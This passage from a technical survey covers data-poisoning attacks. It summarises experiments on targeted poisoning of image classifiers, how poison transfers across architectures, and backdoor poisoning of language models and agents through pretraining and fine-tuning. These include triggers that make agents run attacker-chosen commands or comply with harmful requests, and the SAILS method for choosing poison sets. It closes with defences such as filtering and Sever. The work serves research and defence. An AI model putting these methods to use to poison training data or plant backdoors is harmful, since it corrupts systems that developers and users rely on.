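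Feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching are still common test cases. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) used all three to evaluate a filter for poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught at least 480 of every 500 poisoned images.

### Some images are much harder to attack

Xu and colleagues tested how much difficulty varies by applying gradient matching to 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, trying all nine wrong labels for each. They trained eight victims for each of the 900 target-label pairs, with a 1% budget. Mean success was 78.94%. The attack succeeded on all eight victims for 58.67% of the pairs, but on fewer than 40% of the victims for 17.44% of the pairs.

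Xu and colleagues then looked for ways to predict the difficulty without running an attack. Their simplest measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is the share of checks during clean training in which the network labels the image correctly. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks from different random starts and checked each network after each of its 40 passes over the data, for a total of 4,000 checks per image.

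One car had a score of 0.9988, meaning that the networks labelled it correctly in all but five checks. The attack succeeded 22% of the time on this car, 90% on a car with a score of 0.68 and 99% on one with a score of 0.03. The final network's confidence was a poor substitute for the score in predicting how easy an image was to attack. In one comparison, aeroplanes that were easy to attack had slightly higher final confidence than those that were hard to attack.

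In a larger test, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 most consistently and 50 least consistently classified images in every class. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time in the consistent group and 93.83% in the inconsistent group. The 93.83% may include some successes that required no poison, because clean networks already gave the attacker's label for 1,135 of the 9,000 image-label pairs in the test. Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs when they assessed two finer measures.

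A larger budget did not make up for a hard target. On ten of the hardest images, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with a 1% budget, 78% with 2% and 73% with 5%. On ten of the easiest, it succeeded 70% of the time with a 0.1% budget (50 altered images), about the same rate as the 5% budget (2,500 images) achieved on the hard ones.

The consistency score is the same whichever wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance δ takes the label into account:

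δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the network with weights w_c − ηa labels x_t as y_adv.

Here w_c are the clean weights, and a is again the gradient from the target with the attacker's label. In a two-class logistic model with features of length 1, a target with a score of 2 has δ = 2.27, and one with a score of 0.5 has δ = 0.80. Strictly, δ is a step size rather than a distance, because the weights move by δ‖a‖.

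The other measure estimates the necessary budget by calculating τ, the threshold for model-targeted attacks discussed earlier, for the weights at the end of that step. For most classes, the average τ was between 0.05% and 0.35%, well below the 1% budget. Because τ applies to only one set of weights, it does not prove that a smaller budget is safe.

Both measures usually identified which wrong label was easier to produce. For birds, the hardest label had an average δ of 0.114 and a success rate of 60%, compared with 0.097 and 84% for the easiest. For horses, both measures got the order wrong.

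Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by how well they work on the hardest targets. This is the right test for an attacker who needs one particular image misread. But an attacker who would accept any of several images can choose an easy one, and a defender has to worry about that case too. Even the 47% success rate on consistently classified aeroplanes would seriously threaten a system that must not misread them.

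The consistency score is also better at identifying extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, though −0.511 for bullseye polytope. On TinyImageNet the score failed. For one wrong label, the result was the opposite of what it predicts, with gradient matching succeeding in 66% of trials on the most consistently classified images and 25% on the least. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks' predictions during training to be informative.

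## Do the attacks work when the attacker does not know the training run?

Poison often keeps much of its effect when the victim starts from new random weights or trains with different settings, but it can lose most of it when the victim uses a different architecture. In a test by Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim had the same architecture as the attacker's surrogate, and in 8% when the architectures differed.

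### Random start and batch order

Write s for the victim's starting weights, batch order and other random choices, none of which the attacker knows, and w*(D_p, s) for the weights that training then reaches. A targeted attacker has to

minimise the average over s of ℓ((x_t, y_adv), w*(D_p, s)).

Computing poison against one surrogate replaces this average with a single value of s. MetaPoison was ineffective with one surrogate, and Huang and colleagues found that its success levelled off at about 24 surrogates. But gradient matching reached its 90% success rate on ResNet-18 with a single surrogate.

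Even with well-made poison, an attack's success depends heavily on chance. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet-20 victims at each of three poison levels, with the same bird as the target. None of the clean networks classified the bird as a dog, and almost all did with 5% poison. At 0.5%, the same poison succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The researchers also computed six sets of 500 poisoned images from different random seeds and tested each set on 300 victims. Each set worked on roughly half the victims, so the variation came from the victims' training rather than from how the poison was computed.

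### Optimiser, augmentation and training length

Huang and colleagues also changed the victim's learning rate, batch size and regularisation, and added data augmentation, without recomputing the poison. They trained 30 victim models for each of ten target birds. Augmentation and large changes in learning rate or batch size reduced MetaPoison's success somewhat.

An unexpected optimiser can help the attacker. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested gradient-matching poison computed on a ResNet-18, which altered 1% of CIFAR-10 images by at most 16 brightness levels. The attack succeeded 73% of the time against victims trained with stochastic gradient descent and 80% against victims trained with Adam. Its success rate was lowest, at 58%, when the victim used mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels.

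The 73% is lower than the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported for a similar test. According to He and colleagues, the gap arises because their victim models made 160 passes over the data instead of 40. An attack that works well after a short training run may therefore weaken in a longer one.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) contains the main test of this kind for accuracy-lowering attacks. The poison lowered a standard ResNet-9's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points (from 92.8% to 82.6%), about 70% of the 14.4-point drop on the smooth version used to compute the poison. Both victims were ResNet-9 networks trained on data the attacker knew, so the result provides little evidence about other architectures.

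### Architecture

Lu and colleagues (2022) computed TGDA poison on one MNIST model and then trained other models on the poisoned data. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at a budget ε of 3%.

| Poison computed on | Logistic regression | Multilayer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Multilayer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
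| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison computed on logistic regression did almost nothing to the two networks. This is a failure of transfer, because the same poison worked on the model it was made for. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that poison made for the convolutional network harmed logistic regression more than poison made for logistic regression did. TGDA had therefore failed to find the better poison that existed for logistic regression, so the 2.79 points reflect a failure of optimisation.

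Poison can also transfer better from one architecture to another than in the reverse direction. MetaPoison images made on ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, but images made on VGG13 succeeded much less often on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which their VGG13 lacked, may act as a regulariser while the attacker computes the poison.

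Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on three architectures, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a pixel limit of 8. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

VGG11 could be poisoned, since the attack's success rate on it rose to 35% once the attacker included it among the surrogates. Adding more copies of ResNet-18 made no difference to that rate. The attacker therefore has to guess the right kinds of network, because extra computation on the wrong kind does not compensate.

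He et al. compared three kinds of poison, all made on ResNet-18. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that uses gradient matching. For the two attacks in the middle columns, higher numbers mean the attack was more successful. Error-minimising noise, which is added to every training image, is more successful when test accuracy is lower.

| Victim | Gradient matching, success | Sleeper Agent, success | Error-minimising noise, test accuracy |
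|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 91.8% | 21.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.5% | 30.2% | 21.5% |
| VGG11 | 42.9% | 31.9% | 35.3% |
| Vision transformer | 36.2% | 24.7% | 40.6% |

All three attacks weakened on VGG11 and the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The transformer was pretrained, so its architecture may not be the only reason the attacks weakened on it. The backdoor figures may be unreliable, because the same paper elsewhere reports a different success rate for Sleeper Agent on VGG11, 85.8%, in what appears to be the same setting.

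### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because published attacks were tested under conditions too different to allow comparison. They first reproduced four attacks on CIFAR-10 roughly as published. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and convex polytope 88%. Two backdoor attacks that use optimised images, clean-label and hidden-trigger, reached 86% and 69%.

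The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the victim used data augmentation, feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and convex polytope's to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's fell to 18% when a ResNet-18 replaced the original, less common network. When the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's, feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor each succeeded less than 20% of the time. Feature collision also depended on the exact target photograph, and worked in 7% of trials when the target was flipped horizontally.

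In the final benchmark, every attack poisons 1% of the training images, changes pixels by at most 8 and uses the same random targets. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. In the first two columns, the victim trains a last layer on frozen features. The attacker has that exact network in the first column and a different one in the second. In the third column, the victim trains three architectures from scratch.

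| Attack | Frozen, known network | Frozen, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Bullseye polytope's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the attacker did not have the victim's frozen network. Some of the remaining successes may not be caused by the poison, because a network with 70% accuracy that spreads its errors evenly would give any particular wrong label to about 3% of images even without poisoning.

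A mismatch in architecture does not explain the low scores when the victim network is trained from scratch. On the benchmark's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list bullseye polytope at 3% even on ResNet-18, the same architecture as the surrogate. The attack targets features that do not exist when training begins. For gradient matching, the website lists 25% on MobileNetV2, while Geiping and colleagues measured 36%, but the two sources agree on the other two networks.

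### The rest of the data and the timing of the poison

TGDA and the metagradient attack use the victim's clean training set to compute the poison, while gradient matching needs only the altered images, the target and a trained network. But that network has usually been trained on the same clean images as the victim, so these experiments do not show what happens when the attacker has only similar data.

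The benchmark offers some evidence about attacks on data the network did not see in pretraining. Tests of several attacks on pretrained networks had used CIFAR-10 for both pretraining and the later, poisoned stage. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instead pretrained the network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset with 100 classes, and used CIFAR-10 only for the poisoned stage, every attack except convex polytope did worse.

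An attacker may also not know how many of the poisoned images the victim will collect. Huang and colleagues made 5,000 poisoned dog images, trained the victim on a random 500 of them, and compared the result with that of 500 images made as a complete set. The random subset worked slightly better. They tested only one target bird, but the result suggests that MetaPoison images still work when the victim collects only some of them.

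The timing of the poison matters too. In the original feature-collision test, the victim had already trained on clean data and saw the poison only in the last 20 passes, when its features had largely settled. MetaPoison crafts its poison against surrogate models at different stages of training, so that it can work at any stage. In these experiments, victims trained from scratch make 12 to 200 passes over shuffled data, so they see each poisoned image throughout training. The experiments don't test a victim that sees each image only once.

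### How attackers make poison transfer

Averaging gradients over several surrogate networks removes changes that help against only one of them. Suppose the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to two pixels is (1, 3) on one network and (1, −3) on another. A small step against the first gradient raises the second network's loss by 8 units for every 10 it takes off the first's. The average gradient is (1, 0), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

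In gradient matching, the attacker restarts the poison to guard against a poor local optimum. This does not directly test transfer, because the attacker evaluates every version of the poison on the same surrogates. MetaPoison instead restarts the surrogates, which exposes the poison to new values of s.

The surrogate's loss is also an imperfect predictor of the attack's success. In one MetaPoison test, the loss stopped improving after about 25 updates of the poison, but success on newly trained victims kept rising for up to 200 updates.

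Sharpness-aware poisoning, the method He and colleagues propose, prepares for victims whose weights differ slightly from the surrogate's. Let Q(w) be the attacker's loss at weights w. The attacker solves

minimise over D_p: the largest Q(w* + v) with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where v is a shift in the weights and ρ limits its length. To approximate the worst shift, the attacker uses

v = ρ ∇Q(w*) / ‖∇Q(w*)‖.

In gradient matching, the attacker first applies this shift to the clean surrogate, which makes the target harder to flip. The attacker then aligns the poison's gradient with the target's at the shifted weights. This adds little computation.

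A one-weight example shows the benefit. Let v be the difference between the victim's weight and the surrogate's, and suppose one set of poison gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 + 100v² and another gives 0.2 + v². The first has the lower loss on the surrogate, where v = 0. If retraining moves the weight by 0.1, the first loss rises to 1.1 and the second only to 0.21.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, sharpness-aware poisoning raised gradient matching's success rate from 72.9% to 80.1% at a pixel limit of 16, and from 35.4% to 48.4% at a limit of 8. The reported standard errors are about 3 points, so the 13-point gain at the lower limit is more convincing. When the optimiser, augmentation or architecture changed, the gains were about 5 to 8 points. Small ensembles were less effective than sharpness-aware poisoning, and large ones were about as effective but much slower.

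The theory covers only part of this, because networks from different random starts can have very different weights, and a small neighbourhood of one network contains no other architecture. He and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not explicitly account for architecture, so the evidence that it helps across architectures is purely experimental. It also did not close the gap, since success on VGG11 rose only from 42.9% to 47.6%.

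### Are larger training sets harder to poison?

Lu and colleagues found that two older attacks, the attack on support vector machines and back-gradient optimisation, weakened as the training set grew with poison fixed at 3%. They tested these attacks on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and the result does not cover TGDA. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied targeted and backdoor attacks at 1% poison and found no consistent trend, with feature collision and convex polytope swapping ranks as the dataset grew.

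A larger training set does not necessarily protect a convex model. Copying every clean and poisoned example ten times leaves the average training loss and its minimum unchanged. New clean examples can help by constraining weights that a small dataset leaves poorly determined. But if the percentage of poisoned examples is fixed, a larger training set also gives the attacker more of them to optimise, and a method that handles them one at a time may do this badly. The MNIST experiment does not separate these explanations, so the attacks may have weakened partly because the poisoned examples were less well optimised.

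Targeted attacks have also worked on larger image collections. On TinyImageNet, the benchmark allows 250 poisoned images out of 100,000, and the victim is a VGG16 trained from scratch. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, both higher than on CIFAR-10. These results are some evidence against a rule that larger datasets are harder to poison, but with only 25 trials and a different network, they cannot establish that larger datasets are easier to poison. For language models, the corresponding question is whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

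### Tests on a commercial service

Google Cloud AutoML trains a model on data that a customer uploads and hides the architecture and training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poison images that they had made using MetaPoison on ResNet-20, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. When 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time and barely affected validation accuracy. With 20 models, the standard error of that success rate is at least 8 percentage points.

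Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet's images using a ResNet-18 surrogate, then uploaded the poisoned dataset to a system whose training procedure they did not know. They tried one target in five training runs. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in every run but came first in only one. The poison had a measurable effect, though each pixel could change by up to 32, four times the benchmark's limit.

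## Does optimised poisoning work on language models?

Optimisation can make a backdoor much more effective when the victim fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. There is less evidence about pretraining, the first stage of training on huge collections of text. In the largest poisoning experiments on pretraining, which used no optimisation, about 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

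### Text cannot change gradually

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to predict each token from those before it. An attacker can calculate how a small change to an embedding would affect the loss, but the changed embedding almost never corresponds to a real token. The attacker therefore has to replace whole tokens, rather than make small adjustments like changing a pixel from 100 to 101. A passage of 256 tokens has about 10¹²⁰³ possible versions, which is far too many to try.

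One way to optimise discrete tokens is to use a continuous relaxation. The attacker replaces each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and gives the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities can change gradually, so the attacker can optimise them by following a gradient. The attacker then chooses a real token for each position.

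Replacing the optimised token probabilities with a real token can undo the progress. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings 1 and −1, and the attacker wants to minimise the square of the embedding. Equal probabilities give an average embedding of 0, whose square is 0, but either real token gives a square of 1.

The other difficulty is that few attackers could repeat the pretraining of a large language model even once, whereas with CIFAR-10 they can train a new network for every update of the poison. The methods below therefore use a small surrogate model, repeat only the end of training, or attack fine-tuning instead.

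### Gradient matching on pretraining text

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, adapted gradient matching, the attack that aligns the poison's gradient with the target's, to text. They wanted to help dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt x_s and a secret response y_s, both made of random tokens, and uses the relaxation to find a text x_p that maximises

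cos(∇_w log p(y_s | x_s), ∇_w log p(x_p)),

where p is the probability that a surrogate model assigns. The secret itself never appears in the training data.

They then trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poison. They counted a secret token as learned if it was among the model's most likely predictions, for example the top 20. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a clean model would meet the top-20 standard about 0.04% of the time.

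In a test on the 360-million-weight model with four one-token secrets, the probability of getting the result by chance was as low as 10⁻¹⁴, roughly what four hits out of four would give. A simpler method, which paired tokens from the prompt and response, reached only 10⁻⁴. But inserting the secrets directly worked best, so optimisation helped to hide the target but did not teach it more effectively. The poison was incoherent text, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece as low quality.

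The poison transferred between model sizes. On victims with 135 million weights, the probability of getting the result by chance was 8 × 10⁻⁴ for poison made on the smallest surrogate, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the middle one and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the largest. Those values match hits on one, two and three of the four secrets, so the largest surrogate's apparent advantage over the smallest amounts to two extra secrets.

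With longer secrets, the probability of getting the 1.4-billion-weight model's result by chance was 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison clearly had an effect, but reaching the top 20 is a weaker result than changing the model's answer. A random prompt is also an easy target, because the model learns no competing answer from ordinary text. The owner had to know the victim's architecture and vocabulary, and the experiments took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

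### Editing documents with influence functions

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) edited existing training examples instead. To estimate how a small edit would change the model's behaviour, they used the implicit formula from the convex attacks, with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. They then selected the 100 examples with the most suitable influence scores, edited them to strengthen the desired behaviour, and repeated only the last part of training.

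On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the 45,000 training images and repeated the last of ten training passes. The probability of the attacker's label rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which that label was the network's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because they tried all ten labels on each target image, including the one the network already gave.

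The language results were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a model with 8 million weights on simple stories and tried to make it predict one animal's name where it would normally predict another's. They edited 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps, changing about a tenth of the tokens in each. This usually made the attacker's chosen name more likely, but the model's prediction switched to it at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions.

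Optimised poisoning faced obstacles besides discrete text. In an experiment with simple ciphers, Rosser and colleagues changed the embeddings directly during training, which a real attacker could not do. Even then, the attack could not change predictions the model was very confident about. Repeating only the end of training also favours the attacker, and the effects shrank when this retraining ran for longer. They concluded that there was no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning.

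Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, describe the reliable behaviour changes in *Infusion* as limited to vision. They tested four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using influence functions only to choose which 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples to change. They then rewrote the answers in those examples to encourage or discourage declining to answer. This changed how often the models declined unanswerable questions, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and inconsistent effects. Influence functions may therefore be better for choosing which examples to edit than for calculating the edits.

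### Learning which examples to poison

In a typical fine-tuning backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to ordinary prompts and pairs each prompt with an unwanted answer. Researchers usually choose the prompts at random. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested three backdoors in a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they poisoned.

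Choosing 9 examples from 900 candidates gives about 10²¹ possible sets, which is too many to test. An attacker could score each example with an influence function and take the best nine, but this assumes that a set's effect is the sum of its examples' individual effects. In one setting, a set built one example at a time succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example also succeeded 0% of the time.

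Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained a model to score whole sets, in a method called SAILS:

1. Fine-tune the victim model on several hundred random poison sets and measure how well each one works.
2. Train a small language model to predict a set's effect from its text.
3. Score hundreds of thousands of new sets and test a few of the most promising by fine-tuning on them.
4. Add the results to the scorer's training data and repeat.

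The scorer does not have to be very accurate, because the attacker tests the shortlist. Suppose the best set scored would succeed 80% of the time and the scorer predicts 70%, an underestimate of 10 points. If the scorer overestimates some set on the shortlist by only 5 points, the attacker loses at most 15 points by testing the shortlist instead of every set.

The table compares methods that each used 1,500 fine-tuning runs. The attacker added two to five poisoned examples to 100 or 200 clean ones.

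| Selection method | Refusing ordinary requests | Giving a destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Random, best set | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Influence-based scores, best set | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% |

Much of the improvement over an average random set comes from testing many sets, but SAILS still beats the best random result by 15 to 33 points. A scorer trained on these small runs also helped to choose sets for larger runs, which had 900 or 1,000 clean examples and five or nine poisoned ones. The success rates in the larger runs were 80%, 69% and 58%, compared with averages of 20%, 29% and 34% respectively for random sets.

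SAILS needs no gradients from the victim model, so it also works through a commercial fine-tuning service. Muhamed and colleagues used it to attack Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, by adding two poisoned examples to 200 clean ones. The attack succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for the average random set and 46% for the best of 200 random sets. This is strong evidence that a model's size alone does not prevent optimised poisoning.

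However, the fine-tuning datasets were very small, and the attacker could repeat the victim's training hundreds of times. Doing so cost roughly $75 to $150 in the main experiments. Muhamed and colleagues did not test pretraining, where the same number of full runs would be far too expensive.

### Rewarding a generator with metagradients

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, let a language model write the training texts. A text cannot change gradually, but its weight in the training loss can. Let v_i be the weight of text x_i, normally 1, and let Φ measure whatever property the trained model should have. The generator's reward for that text is the metagradient

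r_i = ∂Φ/∂v_i, calculated at v_i = 1.

If θ stands for the generator's own weights and π_θ(x_i) for the probability that it writes x_i, the generator's update follows

Σ r_i ∇_θ log π_θ(x_i).

Texts with high rewards become more likely, and no gradient has to pass through the tokens.

If the target model takes one step of ordinary gradient descent, the reward is −η⟨∇Φ, ∇ℓ(x_i)⟩. This measures how well the text's gradient lines up with the goal's gradient, much as simple influence scores do. In the experiments, rewards worked when calculated through Adam but not through ordinary gradient descent. Differentiating through several steps generally worked better than through one.

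In one test, Thrush and colleagues had the generator rephrase Wikipedia articles, then trained the older language model GPT-2 on the results for 96 steps. The signs of the changes in a 21-by-21 patch of GPT-2's weights formed a scannable QR code. In another test, the goal was to lower Llama 3.2's loss on text in a particular foreign language. The generator began writing in that language, although its instructions never mentioned the language.

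These results show very precise control over a model's weights, but under conditions that few poisoners would have. The generator produced the entire dataset for this stage of training, so no clean examples counteracted its effect on the weights. The QR code also required nearly 20 million generated texts, and Thrush and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

### Backdoors without optimisation

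Simple poison has worked on much larger pretraining runs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained half of the models, covering all four sizes, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained the other half, all of the two smallest sizes, on half or double that amount of text per weight.

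Souly and colleagues tested a narrow backdoor that was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared. They judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

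In two other tests by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In the first, they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

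### Why the count can matter more than the share

A model with two features shows how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ represents ordinary content and x₂ is 1 only when the trigger is present. Clean examples have x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct output of 1, so they keep w₁ at 1 but have no effect on w₂. Poisoned examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a desired output of −1.

Suppose training takes one step per example, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. If enough clean examples come between the poisoned ones to bring w₁ back to 1, then after k poisoned examples

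w₂ = −2(1 − 0.99ᵏ).

The output with the trigger is 0.21 after 50 poisoned examples, −0.27 after 100 and −0.84 after 250. Adding more clean examples makes no difference.

The effect of adding clean data depends on how the victim model is trained. If each step uses the average gradient over the whole dataset, doubling the clean data roughly halves the poison's effect on w₂ per step. This may explain why, in *Pick Your Poison*, doubling the clean data reduced attack success to 0% when each step used the full dataset, but success still reached 71% in some runs with small random batches.

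A real network also processes the trigger with some of the same weights it uses for ordinary text, so continued training on clean data can gradually remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw the language-switching backdoor weaken slowly during such training.

### Replications and limits in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) tested whether the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share when someone fine-tunes an AI agent, a model that can use software tools, to make hidden tool calls. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the number again predicted success better than the share. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

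More complicated triggers can require far more poison. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors meant to activate only when several strings all appear. When the trigger had ten strings, most runs did not reach the required accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

The attack's success also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that could occur naturally in the agent's work, the attack succeeded on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded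 on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% if every prompt were equally vulnerable. The poisoning budget was about 100 million tokens, 240 times as much text as the earlier study's 250 documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, close to the earlier study's amount, the attack still sometimes succeeded on the largest model. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows that larger models were more vulnerable but does not test whether the required number of documents stays constant as the dataset grows.

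Studies differ on whether backdoors survive later training. Hu and colleagues found that training on human preferences for harmless answers left their backdoor almost unchanged. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used preferences from the same collection and found that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. That backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which the preference data directly discourages. Hu and colleagues' backdoor may have survived because it made models run a hidden command, which is less closely related to those preferences.

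An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, a step Souly and colleagues bypassed by adding theirs directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text that outsiders plant on ordinary websites, and models whether it survives text extraction and quality filtering.

### Lowering general performance is a different problem

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything cannot rely on a trigger that is absent from clean data. Suppose the poisoned examples in the two-feature model have no trigger (x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0) but still have a desired output of −1. The clean and poisoned examples now push w₁ in opposite directions. If λ is the poisoned share of the data, w₁ settles at about 1 − 2λ, and the loss on clean examples rises to 2λ². With the same poisoned share as in the 13-billion-weight model, the output would change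 by about three millionths.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that the rise in clean loss is generally proportional to λ², where λ is the share of poisoned data, when the losses are sufficiently smooth and clean training ends at a well-defined minimum. In their pretraining experiments, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text instead followed Cλᵃ, where a was not a whole number and both C and a varied with model size and training time. They suggest that very uneven curvature causes the difference. In both the theory and the experiments, the damage depended on the share of poison, and the experiments needed larger shares than backdoor studies use.

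They used random poison, so their results do not show the limits of what optimised poison could do. But the optimised attacks on language models described here had narrower goals, such as a secret response, a backdoor or a pattern in the weights. Even the 0.1% poison that planted a backdoor in the agents left their average scores on general tests within one point of the clean models'. A large number of weights therefore does not protect a language model against a backdoor. However, these experiments give no reason to expect that the metagradient attack's 14-point accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 would carry over to a large language model.

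## Can a defender find poisoned data or limit its effect during training?

Defences can stop most known targeted attacks and weaken attacks on overall accuracy, but they usually lower accuracy on clean data by a few percentage points. In one test on CIFAR-10, dropping examples with unusual gradients during training cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to about 2% and lowered test accuracy from 94.95% to 92.50%. However, researchers usually test defences against attackers who did not expect any defence, and repairing a model after training has proved difficult.

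### Filtering out suspicious examples

A defender can filter out images with impossible pixel values without losing any clean images. The gradient cancelling attack did little damage on CIFAR-10 when its poisoned images were limited to valid values.

Poison that consists of valid images is harder to recognise. One common defence is to train a model and discard the examples with the highest loss. This worked fairly well for Koh and his co-authors on a linear classifier, but a deep network can fit the poison as well as the clean data, and unusual clean images may keep a high loss. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried this defence against gradient matching in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. Dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed mostly clean images and left enough poison for the attack to work.

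Another filter compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space and discards the example if most of those labels differ from its own. This filter is well suited to detecting feature collision, because a poisoned dog image with the features of a fish lies among fish images in that space. Gradient matching does not need such a collision, and the filter reduced its success rate only from 25% to 21%.

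Spectral signatures, a related method, finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and discards the examples furthest from the class average in that direction. Activation clustering groups the examples in each class by their features and discards any group that looks abnormal.

### Sever and the size of the poison's gradients

Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for outliers among gradients instead of features. The defender trains a model on all the data and computes each example's gradient g_i at the trained weights. Let ḡ be the average gradient. The defender then finds the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

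Σ ⟨g_i − ḡ, v⟩².

The defender computes the top singular direction of the centred gradients. Each example's outlier score is the squared projection of its centred gradient onto that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

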